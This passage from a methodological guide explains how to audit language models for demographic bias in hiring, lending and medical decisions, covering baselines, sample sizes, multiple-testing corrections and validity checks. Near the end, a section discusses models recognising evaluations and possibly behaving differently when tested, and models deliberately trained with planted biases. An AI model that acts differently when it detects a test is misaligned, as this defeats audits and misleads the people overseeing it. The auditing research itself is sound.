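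Turning a scale into a yes-or-no outcome can hide a disparity. Bellibatlu and colleagues recorded pain treatment on a four-step scale (no drug, an anti-inflammatory, a weak opioid, a strong opioid). Their yes-or-no outcome was whether the patient got any opioid. A model that gave one group weak opioids and another strong ones would show no difference on that outcome.

When there are more than two groups, it is also easy to compare scores against the wrong baseline. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) gave models fictitious profiles under names that signalled six combinations of race and sex. For each profile, they measured the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores. In an early draft, they compared this gap with the difference between two runs of the same prompt and read the ratio of about 2.4 as substantial disparity. But the range of six random numbers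 is wider, on average, than the difference between two. If the noise is normally distributed, the expected ratio is 2.25 even with no disparity.

They corrected the comparison and added a test that shuffles the group labels within each profile, to see whether some groups consistently score higher. The two methods gave different results in four hiring tests, where the groups had a consistent order even though the scores were spread no wider than noise would produce. White male names came last in all four, and the highest and lowest group averages were 1.4 to 2.7 points apart on a 100-point scale. In two other tests, the scores were spread wider than noise would produce, but the groups had no consistent order. With only five names per group, the order could reflect particular names rather than race or sex.

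The effect on decisions also varied. Without extra instructions, Anthropic's Sonnet advanced 50.0% of applicants with White male names and 64.6% of those with Black female names. Llama 3.1 8B's scores also ranked the groups in a consistent order, but the lowest group's selection rate was 97% of the highest group's.

### When the model's probabilities are hidden

Probabilities would often give an auditor the most precise results, but many hosted models don't return them. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, a Chinese-language guide to using Claude through OpenAI's software, lists the log-probability field as always empty. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an error message that reasoning models don't support log-probabilities. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user got them with reasoning switched off, but not when the model also had to answer in a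 fixed format. An auditor who switches reasoning off to get probabilities is testing a different system from one that reasons before it decides.

An auditor can estimate a probability from repeated draws. To distinguish 0.95 from 0.85 in a single case with 80% power, she would need about 140 draws under each name, but she needs far fewer per case to estimate the average gap across cases.

Log-odds and distances are harder to estimate from samples. If P(yes) is 0.95, ten draws will all be "yes" about 60% of the time, which makes the estimated log-odds infinite. Estimated distances are too large on average, because two small samples rarely match exactly even when the underlying probabilities are equal. If a model says yes 90% of the time under both names, ten draws under each give an average JSD of about 0.043, twice the true JSD between yes rates of 95% and 85%. The auditor can correct for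 this by shuffling the draws between the two names many times and checking how large a distance arises by chance.

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) extends the idea to free text. It converts sampled answers into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and tests whether changing the prompt shifted their distribution, without needing access to probabilities. A shift doesn't show which group got better answers, so the auditor also has to score them.

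### Comparing a demographic change with a paraphrase

Changing a patient's sex in a prompt also changes the wording, and a model may react to the wording rather than the meaning. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that auditors should compare every demographic change with a harmless edit of about the same size.

Their main baseline is a paraphrase. They calculated what share of a prompt's tokens the demographic change altered, then asked GPT-5.2 to reword the original prompt while changing the same share, to within half a percentage point. GPT-5.2 had up to 50 attempts, and if none was close enough, they generally kept the nearest one that didn't exceed the target. In a message from a 28-year-old woman about pain in her arms, swapping her sex changed one of 58 tokens. The matched paraphrase replaced "somewhat intense ache" with "fairly intense ache".

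The size of the baseline edit affects how many answers change. Llama 3.1 8B changed 6% of its answers about whether patients could manage at home when paraphrases altered 5% of the tokens, and 14% when they altered 60%. Comparing a one-word swap with a complete rewrite would therefore make the swap look harmless.

Yang and colleagues first compared gender swaps with paraphrases on 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, leaving out those where gender was clinically relevant. Swapping the patient's gender changed the answer of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in 14.9% of cases, but paraphrasing changed it in 14.1%. Without the paraphrases, an auditor might have attributed all the changes in the gender-swap test to gender.

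The difference of 0.8 points has a one-sided p-value of 0.27, which implies a 95% interval of roughly −2 to +3 points, so gender could still add about 3 points to the flip rate. In a 70-billion-parameter model, swapping gender did change more answers than paraphrasing (7.4% against 6.0%, p = 0.04).

Next they reanalysed MedPerturb, a dataset whose creators had reported that clinical models were sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Two Llama 3.1 models answered three yes-or-no questions about each of 100 patients: whether the patient could manage at home, should visit a clinic, and needed tests or a referral. The team swapped the patient's gender, removed it, or made the writing more uncertain or more colourful. They measured the effects of these changes with flip rate, KL, JSD and two measures of how well the original decisions predict the new ones, *mutual information* and the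 *phi coefficient*.

Of the 120 tests against paraphrases, five were significant after correction, all for colourful writing in the smaller model. None of the 60 gender tests was significant.

Rerunning the same prompt was a weaker check than paraphrasing it. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers more than rerunning the prompt did. In 12 of those 14, the edit did not change the answers significantly more than a paraphrase did. Yang and colleagues note that the two checks also use different statistics, so the choice of baseline may not explain the whole difference.

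### When a disparity is no larger than the noise

A paraphrase baseline keeps an auditor from reporting general instability as bias, but it can also hide bias if she compares only how often decisions change. In the invented audit with 100 pairs, changing the name altered ten decisions, seven against Black applicants and three in their favor. Suppose that paraphrasing the same résumés also changes ten decisions, five in each direction. Both edits have a flip rate of 10%, so comparing flip rates shows no effect of the name beyond the baseline. Yet the name change reduces the number of Black applicants shortlisted by 4 in every 100, while paraphrasing leaves the total shortlisted unchanged.

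More sensitive measures have the same problem. Suppose paraphrases move the log-odds up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Changing the name adds the same amount of noise but also lowers the log-odds by 0.2 in every case, which is about 5 percentage points for an applicant with a 50% chance. A test of the signed changes would need about 50 cases to detect this shift with 80% power. A test of whether the name produces larger distances than the paraphrase would need about 1,100, if all cases start from the same probability. With 100 cases, the distance test would miss the shift about four times in five.

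In their simulations, Yang and colleagues took the log-odds from their MedPerturb prompts, added random noise to represent ordinary sensitivity, and then added more noise to represent the effect of an edit. JSD and KL detected moderate effects almost every time, while flip rate, mutual information and phi detected them little more often than the 5% expected by chance. When 99 of 100 original answers were "yes", mutual information and phi never detected an effect. These are good reasons to prefer probabilities to decisions when looking for extra variability. But the simulated effects averaged zero, so we can't infer much from them about the power to detect a steady disadvantage.

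In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested embedding models that rank résumés by their similarity to a job advertisement. Replacing a name with another from the same group pushed résumés out of the top five about as often as changing the race or sex did. But for Mistral's model, 63% of male-named résumés in the top five dropped out when given a female name, compared with 28% of female-named résumés given a male name. General brittleness may explain part of the unfairness, but Seshadri and colleagues write that such insights "do not change discriminatory impact".

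### Testing the direction of the change

Yang and colleagues did test direction in an experiment on occupations. They gave two Qwen3 models 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. They swapped the gendered words and used regression to estimate the shift relative to a paraphrase. Making a biography female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 in both models, with p-values far below 10⁻²⁰.

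The decisions hardly changed. For the larger model, the gender swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing did. Most answers had probabilities so extreme that a shift of 0.5 in log-odds did not flip them. Such a shift would lower 50% to 38%, but 99.9% only to 99.8%. On a separate set of 1,724 biographies, the smaller model's extra flips were no longer significant, while the shift in log-odds remained clear. An audit of decisions alone could have reported no difference between men and women, which would have been nearly right for these biographies but not for a set with more borderline cases.

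A reanalysis of DiscrimEval, an earlier benchmark of high-stakes decisions such as loans and hiring, did not test the direction of effects. It compared a 60-year-old White man with 14 profiles that changed his gender, race or age, in 70 scenarios. In Llama 3.1 70B, making the person Black raised the log-odds of a favourable decision by an average of 1.00, enough to turn an even chance into 73%. After correction, none of the 14 contrasts differed significantly from paraphrasing in either the 8B or the 70B model.

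None of the five measures in that reanalysis shows who gains. Yang and colleagues explain that their regression fits poorly because each profile is a separate category compared with one reference person. But they had log-odds for both the changed profile and the paraphrase in every scenario, so they could have run a simpler signed test by subtracting one from the other and testing whether the average difference was zero. The published average of 1.00 has no standard error, and a few scenarios with very large shifts could have produced it. Neither that average nor the result of 0 out of 14 therefore establishes whether the model consistently favours Black applicants.

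Their rerun of Q-Pain, a test of bias in pain treatment, has a different weakness. In GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, 5 of 28 comparisons between groups were significant. Three involved Asian men, whose probability of being refused treatment was 2.2 to 2.9 points higher than the comparison group's. In four of the five significant comparisons, paraphrasing also had a significant effect, which the team took as a reason to doubt that race was responsible. But a paraphrase that raised everyone's chance of refusal equally would also have a significant effect, without changing the gap between groups.

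They also ran signed regressions on Q-Pain with GPT-2 Large and the two Qwen3 models. Only one of 12 was significant, but each used just 50 patient descriptions. For Asian and White patients in Qwen3-8B, the estimated shift was −0.11, and its p-value implies a 95% interval from about −0.7 to +0.5. That interval includes a shift as large as the one they found for gender and occupation.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. Paraphrases can change the meaning of a medical description, which makes the baseline too large and real effects harder to detect. For example, a doctor might take a "fairly intense" ache slightly more seriously than a "somewhat intense" one. They also say that their medical datasets are small, that JSD and KL require probabilities many providers hide, and that their DiscrimEval results don't contradict the original study, which tested a different model.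 They advise reading a null result to mean that the test couldn't distinguish an effect from the baseline, not necessarily that there was no effect.

### Matching the comparison to the question

An auditor can use several of these comparisons in one study, provided she doesn't treat the answer to one question as the answer to another.

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Average outcomes for two groups, with direction | Does one group get worse results? |
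| Changing the name and rerunning the same prompt | Does the name change answers more than chance does? |
| Changing the name and paraphrasing, by size of change | Does the name disturb answers more than a similar edit? |
| Changing to another group's name and to one from the same group | Does the group matter, beyond the particular name? |

Only the average difference in outcomes shows whether the model puts a group at a disadvantage, so that is the result to test against the equivalence margin. The other comparisons help explain it. For example, if a paraphrase changes as many answers as a name does, the developer may need to make the model more consistent in general as well as correct any bias.

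A harmless edit can also serve as a baseline for measures that show the direction of a change. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) inserted "White", "Black" or the irrelevant word "standing" at the same place in a prompt and measured the change in F1, an accuracy score, on a selection task. Across five models, "Black" raised the average score by 0.102 and "White" by 0.025, while "standing" lowered it by 0.008. Merely adding a word therefore doesn't explain the effect of "Black". Subtracting the effect of "standing" also preserves the direction of the change, which comparing flip rates would lose.

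When an audit varies names, the auditor can put both versions of the résumé into every paraphrase of the prompt and see how much the gap depends on the wording. If Black-named applicants are about 4 points behind in each of five paraphrases, and the intervals are narrow, sensitivity to wording is a poor explanation for the gap, even if each paraphrase changes a tenth of the decisions.

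## Calculating how many cases are needed

The hypothetical audit with 100 pairs had about a 24% chance of detecting a 4-point gap. With 480 pairs, the chance would have been 80%. An auditor can calculate these chances before sending any prompts if she has chosen the smallest gap she wants to detect and can estimate how often the two decisions in a pair will differ.

### Yes-or-no decisions

Let *g* be the gap and *d* the share of discordant pairs, both written as proportions. For 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of independent pairs is about

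n = 7.85 × (d − g²) / g²

This comes from scoring each pair +1 if the model shortlists only the White-named applicant, −1 if it shortlists only the Black-named one, and 0 if it treats them alike. The scores have a mean of g and a variance of d − g². An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant. If the true gap is 1.96 standard errors, about half of audits will detect it. For 80% of audits to detect it, the gap must be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Squaring the unrounded total gives the multiplier of 7.85. For 90% power, the multiplier is 10.5.

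| Gap to detect (points) | Matched pairs, 10% discordant | Résumés per group without matching |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 310 | 1,560 |
| 4 | 480 | 2,450 |
| 2 | 1,950 | 9,800 |
| 1 | 7,840 | 39,200 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed. The last column assumes that the model shortlists about half of each group and that every résumé is different. The variance is then about 0.5 instead of 0.1, so the auditor needs five times as many résumés per group. Matching reduces the sample size less when more pairs are discordant. If a model shortlisted each application at random with a 50% chance, half of all pairs would be discordant and matching would not reduce the sample size at all.

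Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, measured discordance in 1,707 comparisons between a language model and a compressed copy. The typical rate ranged from 3.4% to 14.1% across benchmarks and didn't consistently rise or fall with their difficulty. It was 4.8% on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and 14.0% on the easier MMLU. An auditor therefore can't guess d from how difficult her cases look.

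As *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) points out, the minimum detectable effect depends on the contrast being tested as well as the sample size. In Gao and colleagues' test of race, discordance ranged from 2% to 15% across models. With the same 24,024 pairs, the smallest detectable gap was about 0.26 points in the model with the lowest discordance and 0.70 points in the model with the highest.

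The analysis also has to account for the matching. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, searched seven models for biases that the models' written reasoning didn't mention. Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate was 6.0 percentage points higher when loan applications described the applicant as belonging to an ethnic minority. The published 95% interval of 2.7 to 9.3 points comes from a method for independent samples, while the p-value from their paired test implies an interval of roughly 4.4 to 7.6. Ignoring the pairing widened the interval about as much as discarding three-quarters of the data would have. It also explains why 17 of the 52 biases that passed a strict significance test have intervals that include zero.

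### Ratings

For ratings, the minimum detectable effect is 2.80 times the standard error of the contrast. Detecting an average difference of *g* therefore takes about 7.85 × *s*² / *g*² pairs, where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs. On a scale from 1 to 5, with *s* at 0.5, an auditor needs about 200 pairs to detect an average difference of 0.1 and 785 to detect 0.05.

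*Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) compared the career advice that two models gave to users from different groups, starting from 30 prompts. Thirty prompts are enough to detect a difference of about half a standard deviation, as the paper acknowledges. Detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation would take about 785 prompts.

Averaging several draws for each prompt can reduce s, because s includes the model's own randomness. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example using HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With separate samples, two models had to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant. Pairing lowered this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowered it to between 2 and 4. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recounts an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* in which extra answers per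 question cut the minimum detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5%.

The required sample size grows with the square of the standard error, so a plan that underestimates the standard error can call for far too few cases. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarizes Messing's findings as showing standard errors that are 40% to 60% too small. If an auditor's standard errors are off by that much, she will need between 3 and 6 times as much independent data as she expected.

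### Showing that a gap is small

An equivalence test with margin δ needs about 8.56 × d / δ² pairs for 80% power if the true gap is zero. With 10% discordance and a 2-point margin, that is 2,140 pairs, slightly more than the 1,950 needed to detect a 2-point gap.

The number of cases needed rises quickly if the model has even a small gap, g, because the test must then distinguish that gap from the margin, δ. If the gap is large enough that only the nearer limit matters, the formula becomes 6.18 × (d − g²) / (δ − g)².

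| True gap (points) | Pairs needed to show it is under 2 points |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,140 |
| 0.5 | 2,750 |
| 1 | 6,200 |
| 1.5 | 24,700 |

An auditor who plans for a gap of exactly zero will therefore often get an inconclusive result from a model whose true gap is negligible. It is safer to plan for the largest gap she expects from an acceptable model.

The two formulas use different multipliers because, when the true gap is zero, a chance error in either direction can push the interval past a limit. The auditor therefore has to split the 20% risk of failure into 10% on each side, which replaces 0.84 with 1.28. Singh's tables of required sample sizes assume a true difference of zero but still use 0.84. At 10% discordance and a 2-point margin, his formula gives 1,546 items, enough for only 60% power. His figure for MMLU, 2,164 items, should be about 3,000. The same error led him to state that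 detecting a difference takes more items than showing equivalence at the same margin.

*MisconceptDialogue* (2026) tested whether versions of an AI mathematics tutor were equivalent, but its 530 results per version were too few for a margin of 5 points. Only 3 of the 15 comparisons showed equivalence at that margin, while all 15 did at 10 points. Judging by the published intervals, two identical versions would have had about a 27% chance of passing at 5 points, so the test would produce three or four passes in 15 even if all the versions were identical. The analysis treated the versions as separate samples although they used the same scenarios, and a paired test might have found equivalence in more comparisons.

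### What raises the number

These figures are for independent pairs. If pairs share a case, the auditor needs to multiply the number of pairs by the design effect, 1 + ρ(n − 1) in Kish's formula. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI coding tools, used a pilot to plan its sample as though pairs were independent. It later ran 36 tasks 13 times each, giving 468 pairs per model. The design effect ranged from 2.4 to 12.4, so those pairs carried as much information as 38 to 195 independent ones.

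Adding groups also increases the number of model calls needed. With four races and two sexes, an auditor can compare seven groups with White men. If she divides 1,950 pairs among the seven, each comparison gets about 280 pairs and can detect only gaps of at least 5.3 points. To keep the original precision, she has to run all 1,950 cases under eight names, which takes 15,600 calls instead of 3,900.

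*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Antonio Ferrara, 2026) describes a "no-power zone", where a subgroup is so small that the data could not reveal unfairness. In records of real people, the number of older Black women may be fixed at 40, but an auditor who writes her own prompts can create as many cases as she can pay for. In a counterfactual audit, a subgroup therefore usually falls in the no-power zone because of the budget.

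Testing whether a gap differs between two settings takes even more cases. If half the cases are engineering jobs and half are nursing jobs, each half gives a noisier estimate of the gap than the full set does, and the difference between the two estimates includes the error in both. The standard error of that difference is twice that of the overall gap, so detecting a 2-point difference between the two gaps takes about 7,800 pairs in total, four times as many as detecting an overall gap of 2 points.

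Vohra and Ravikiran's main test was of this kind. They tested whether models favoured Black-named applicants when rating them one at a time and penalised them when ranking them side by side. The estimated difference between formats was 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.17. They acknowledge that this interval could contain a reversal as large as the one that prompted the study, and they base their conclusion on equivalence tests for each format instead.

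### Correcting for many tests

An audit that makes 36 independent comparisons at the 5% level has an 84% chance of at least one false alarm if there are no disparities. The Bonferroni correction brings this below 5% by requiring a p-value under 0.05/36, or 0.0014. Detecting a 2-point gap with 80% power then requires about 4,060 pairs instead of 1,950. If the auditor applies the correction but keeps 1,950 pairs, the power to detect each 2-point gap falls to 35%.

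The same trade-off appears in *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which tested language models as stand-ins for survey respondents. With a sample of 100, correction raised the smallest detectable effect from 0.28 to 0.50 standard deviations. Changing the respondent's gender had an effect of 0.12, which even the uncorrected test would usually have missed.

Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni and never finds fewer disparities. The auditor sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/36, the next with 0.05/35 and so on, stopping at the first one above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of reported disparities that are false alarms. The auditor finds the largest p-value that is no larger than its rank times 0.05/36, then reports that disparity and every one with a smaller p-value.

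If an audit makes ten comparisons, five with p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.012 and 0.018 and five with p-values above 0.1, it would report two disparities under Bonferroni, three under Holm and five under Benjamini–Hochberg. Benjamini–Hochberg misses fewer real disparities, but it allows more false alarms when some of the disparities are real. It helps most when there are many disparities to find. If only one of 36 groups faces a disparity, that group's p-value usually has to be about as small as Bonferroni would require.

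Vohra and Ravikiran applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple comparisons, and none of their 36 contrasts remained significant. Yet in lending, models rated Black-named applicants 0.045 points higher on the five-point scale, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.074. That interval implies a p-value of about 0.002, which would be strong evidence if lending ratings had been the only planned test. Reporting that no difference survived correction is therefore a weaker claim than reporting that no difference was found. A vendor could exploit the correction by adding unimportant comparisons, because each one makes differences in the others harder to detect. The auditor can prevent this by naming a few main comparisons in advance and publishing the uncorrected intervals for all of them. If she requires every group to pass an equivalence test, she needs no correction.

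### Simulating the audit

The formulas are unreliable when pairs share both cases and names, when discordant pairs are rare, or when the auditor plans to use a mixed model or stop early. In those situations, she can simulate many datasets with a known gap, analyse each one, and count how often the analysis detects the gap.

```
choose the gap, the cases, the names and the draws per prompt
repeat 2,000 times:
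    give each case a baseline and its own gap around the chosen gap
    give each name its own small effect
    for each case, name and draw:
        compute P(yes) and sample a yes or no
    run the planned analysis on the invented answers
    record whether it finds a significant gap
    record whether it passes the equivalence test
power = share of runs with a significant gap
```

If power is too low, she adds cases or names and runs the simulation again. With 2,000 repetitions, a power estimate of 80% has a standard error of about 0.9 points. She should also run the simulation with the gap set to zero, to see how often the analysis raises a false alarm, and with the gap set to the margin, to see how often it wrongly declares equivalence. In *FairTree*, Debelak (2026) used simulations to compare two ways of searching for subgroups on which a model performs badly. Both had a satisfactory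 false alarm rate, but one had more power, a difference that formulas alone might not have revealed.

The results depend on the assumed variation between cases and between names. An auditor who is unsure how large these are should try several values and plan for an unfavourable one.

### Small pilots and rare disagreements

Most auditors estimate d from a pilot, but estimates from small pilots are imprecise. If 3 of 30 pairs are discordant, the 95% interval for d runs from about 2% to 27%, so detecting a 2-point gap could take anywhere from about 400 to 5,200 pairs. A pilot with 30 discordant pairs in 300 narrows this range to between 1,300 and 2,700. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises adding a safety margin to any estimate from a pilot. Planning for the upper end of the interval is one way to do this.

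Taking the gap itself from a pilot is riskier still. *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models in Emergency Intensive Care Unit* compared the diagnoses of four models. In a pilot of 30 cases, one model scored 72% and another 54%, and the researchers adopted the 18-point difference as the smallest that mattered clinically. After correcting for six comparisons, they calculated that they needed 156 cases. But the pilot's discordant pairs, seven favouring the first model and four favouring the second, imply a gap of only 10 points, which would take about 430 cases to detect.

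When discordant pairs are rare, the number of pairs needed also depends on the choice of test. If the model favours White names in 5% of pairs and never favours Black ones, the formula gives 149 pairs for 80% power, of which only about seven would be discordant. The exact McNemar test needs at least six discordant pairs to reach significance here, which gives it 76% power. The *mid-p* version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split, needs five and has 87% power. Fagerland and colleagues found that switching from the standard McNemar test to the mid-p version adds at most three pairs to the required sample. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* reports that published formulas also differ slightly. It doesn't recommend a single formula, but it describes how the free program G*Power calculates exact power.

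### Looking at the results early

Auditors who pay for each call may want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. But stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 raises the false-alarm rate, from 5% to about 14% with five equally spaced checks. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that anyone who keeps checking indefinitely is certain to get a significant result eventually, even if there is no effect. Stopping at the first successful equivalence test clears too many unfair models.

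One remedy is to fix the number of checks in advance and make the early ones stricter. For four equally spaced checks, the O'Brien–Fleming method, which comes from clinical trials, requires p-values below about 0.00005, 0.004, 0.019 and 0.043. Since the final threshold is close to 0.05, allowing early stopping reduces power only slightly.

Arcuschin and colleagues used a version of this method. They also dropped a suspected bias if, given the results so far, it had less than a 1% chance of reaching significance. Together, the two rules cut the cost by about a third. Dropping a comparison this way is sensible in a search for biases, but it doesn't show that the bias is small, because the audit stops collecting the data that would have narrowed the interval.

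Zhou and colleagues use a method that lets an auditor check the results after every case. She starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis, at odds that would be fair if it were true. If it is true, the chance that her stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so she can stop and reject the hypothesis if it does. In some of their experiments, 20 observations were enough. The auditor is looking for any sizeable subgroup on which a system performs below a set standard, and she may seek out difficult cases. She can't use results from cases chosen this way to estimate an average gap between groups.

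Extending a finished audit is also a form of sequential testing. When Vohra and Ravikiran extended their hiring rankings from 150 bundles to 750, the interval for Black-named applicants shrank from a width of 0.22 positions to 0.10, close to what the square-root rule predicts. They disclosed that they had seen the first estimate before ordering the extension. The final equivalence test had a p-value of 0.013, so it would pass even if they halved the threshold to allow for two attempts.

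### Power after the results are in

Some researchers respond to a null result by calculating their study's power to detect the gap they observed. *The Abuse of Power* (Hoenig and Heisey, 2001) shows that this "observed power" is determined by the p-value and adds no information to it. A p-value of 0.05 corresponds to observed power of about 50%, and larger p-values correspond to lower power.

In the audit with 100 pairs, a seven-to-three split gives observed power of 24%, a six-to-four split gives 10%, and an even split gives 5%. The design and its real power to detect a 4-point gap are the same in all three cases. Observed power can therefore never support the claim that a non-significant result is reassuring because the study had high power.

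Hoenig and Heisey also warn against treating the minimum detectable effect as an upper limit on the true effect. In their example, a study has 97% power to detect an effect of 4, but its 95% confidence interval reaches 4.01 and so still includes 4.

Other calculations after the fact are legitimate. Replication Index's *The Use of "Post-Hoc Power" Calculations* (2026) objects that critics often condemn every power analysis done after data collection, when the problem is using the study's own estimate of the effect. A reader can sensibly ask what chance an audit's design had of detecting a 2-point gap, if the 2 points come from outside the study. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a study of how different models use stored memories, reports that its smallest detectable difference was 0.033, almost four times the 0.009 it observed, and concludes that its data can't distinguish a small effect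 from none. Its confidence interval, −0.014 to 0.033, shows the same uncertainty more directly.

### Why small audits exaggerate

*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) recommends design calculations after a study as well as before it. These estimate how much a statistically significant estimate is likely to exaggerate the true effect, and how often it will have the wrong sign. With 10% discordance, the normal approximation gives these results.

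| True gap (points) | Pairs | Power | Average size of significant estimates (points) | Share in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 24% | 8.0 | 0.2% |
| 4 | 480 | 80% | 4.5 | Under 0.1% |
| 1 | 100 | 6% | 7.5 | 18% |
| 1 | 480 | 11% | 3.5 | 4% |

With 100 pairs, statistically significant estimates are about the same size whether the true gap is 4 points or 1 point. When the true gap is 1 point, nearly one in five significant estimates shows the wrong group being favoured.

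The biases that Arcuschin and colleagues detected average 3.4 points, which is below the minimum detectable effect of 4 to 5 points they give for a typical comparison. That minimum assumes 20% discordance, at which their test would miss a true 3.4-point bias more often than it detected one, and would overestimate the biases it did detect. The actual discordance ranged from 5% to 20%. At 5%, the minimum detectable effect is half as large, so some of the 52 estimates are probably much more inflated than others.

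Exaggerated estimates also lead to more small audits. An auditor who reads that a model has an 8-point gap and plans to detect a gap of that size will calculate that she needs about 115 pairs. If the true gap is 4 points, she has a 27% chance of detecting it. She will probably report no significant difference, and readers may conclude that the developer has fixed the problem.

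## Checking that the audit could have found a disparity

The power formulas assume that if a model treats groups differently, the difference will appear in its answers. But an audit can miss a disparity because the model ignores the names, copies its answers from the prompt, gives nearly everyone the same answer, or behaves differently when it recognises a test. Calculating power doesn't detect these problems, some of which make an audit look more precise than it is.

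### Whether the model registers the cue

The simplest check is to show the model a résumé in a separate session and ask what background the applicant probably has, with "cannot tell" as an option. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, did this with nine open models and 620 versions of 20 Australian résumés. The versions differed only in a section on activities and interests, which hinted at a background such as Vietnamese or First Nations. Every model identified the background every time when the hints were explicit. With the faintest hints, the models' success rates ranged from 9% to 69%.

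When the models scored the same résumés for suitability, any common effect of ethnic background was below 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. This null result is more convincing because the models had shown they could identify the background, at least from the clearer hints.

A model's answers to such questions may not reflect how it screens applicants. It may infer an applicant's race when asked but ignore it while screening, or refuse to answer and still treat people differently. *Uncovering Name-Based Biases in Large Language Models Through Simulated Trust Game* (2024) describes models that refused to infer race from names but still showed biases triggered by surnames.

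### Copied answers and ceilings

A model may copy its answer from the prompt. In a pilot by Young and Matthews, models repeated the patient's own pain rating in 61% to 100% of answers, depending on the model. The auditor should compare the answers with any numbers in the case. If many match, the auditor should remove those numbers unless the deployed system will see them too, because copying is then part of how it treats patients.

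A *ceiling effect* occurs when nearly all answers are at the top of the scale. Suppose a Black-associated name lowers the log-odds of being shortlisted by 0.4. An applicant with a 50% chance drops to 40%, but one with a 98% chance drops only to 97%. If every test case is as strong as the second applicant, an audit with 2,000 pairs would typically give a 90% interval from about 0.1 to 1.8 points. The audit would pass an equivalence test with a 2-point margin, although borderline applicants face a 10-point gap. The interval is narrow because the two names get different decisions in so few pairs, and this makes the audit look especially reliable.

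In Chen and Xiao's screening test, most models shortlisted everyone. Young and Matthews found that 9 of 17 model configurations offered opioids in nearly every case. This ceiling effect depends on the model as well as the cases. In Morla and colleagues' lending test, one model approved 93.8% of borderline applications and another approved 56.0%.

When ratings are close to the top of the scale, a gap can seem to shrink or grow depending on how it is calculated. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) compared models' emotional ratings for Black and White personas before and after the models were told that a headline was false. Llama's racial gap narrowed in absolute terms on three measures as its ratings bunched near the top, but it grew on four measures when calculated with odds ratios.

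The auditor should calculate the share of "yes" answers for each case in a pilot. An overall rate of 50% isn't reassuring if the model always accepts half the cases and always rejects the rest. She can add cases near the model's cutoff and report their results separately from those for the mix of cases that the deployed system will face.

### Recognising a test

Four copies of one résumé under four names are easy to recognise as a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that leading models can often recognise evaluations. They also found that a question that detects this recognition well in one model can do little better than chance in another. Researchers with access to a model's internal activations don't have to rely on its answers. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), simple classifiers trained on those activations distinguished test prompts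 from deployment prompts in all six open models studied.

A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily change its answers. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that detection and behaviour can diverge substantially across 37 open models. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a finding that awareness has limited effect on behaviour even when models state it.

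A more useful check is to tell the model that it is being tested and see whether the gap changes. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, added a note saying this to every prompt, and measured bias fell in almost all the models. If a racial gap also shrinks when the note is added, the model is less biased when told about a test, and the original prompts had not already caused the full reduction. If the gap is near zero with and without the note, the check is inconclusive, because the model may have recognised the test without being told.

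The auditor can also disguise the comparison by sending one application at a time or mixing applications of different quality. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) found that racial gaps in charity payments were three to four times larger in disguised prompts. The measure counted gaps in either direction, however, so random variation may explain part of the increase.

### Planted disparities and placebos

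A *positive control* is a disparity of known size that the auditor creates to see whether the audit finds it. What she learns depends on where she introduces it. If she does so by editing the model's answers, she tests only her software and statistics.

This is still worth doing. A *placebo arm*, a comparison with no demographic difference, provides suitable data. She runs a second set of White names as large as the first, shuffles all the names into two made-up groups, and applies the planned analysis. Over many shuffles, about 5% should show a significant gap. She then adds a 2-point gap to each shuffle, and the share she detects estimates the audit's power under the model's actual variation. The added gap should be close to the equivalence margin. Morla and colleagues added a 25-point penalty to a simulated model's scores, which could expose broken software but not an audit too weak to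 find small gaps.

The auditor can also test the model by planting a disparity in the prompt. Telling it to score résumés with certain names lower shows whether it can act on the names. Removing a year of experience from one version of each résumé shows whether its decisions can change.

Some researchers plant a bias in the model itself. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes models trained to show biases, including a racial one in clinical answers, and an AI agent that investigates them. The researchers matched the accuracy of the agent's starting examples so that it couldn't find the bias just by looking for wrong answers. For *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), researchers trained a toxic-comment classifier on labels they had flipped at different rates for different groups. These controls come closest to a real audit, but the auditor has to be able to train the model, and a deliberate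 bias may be easier to find than an accidental one.

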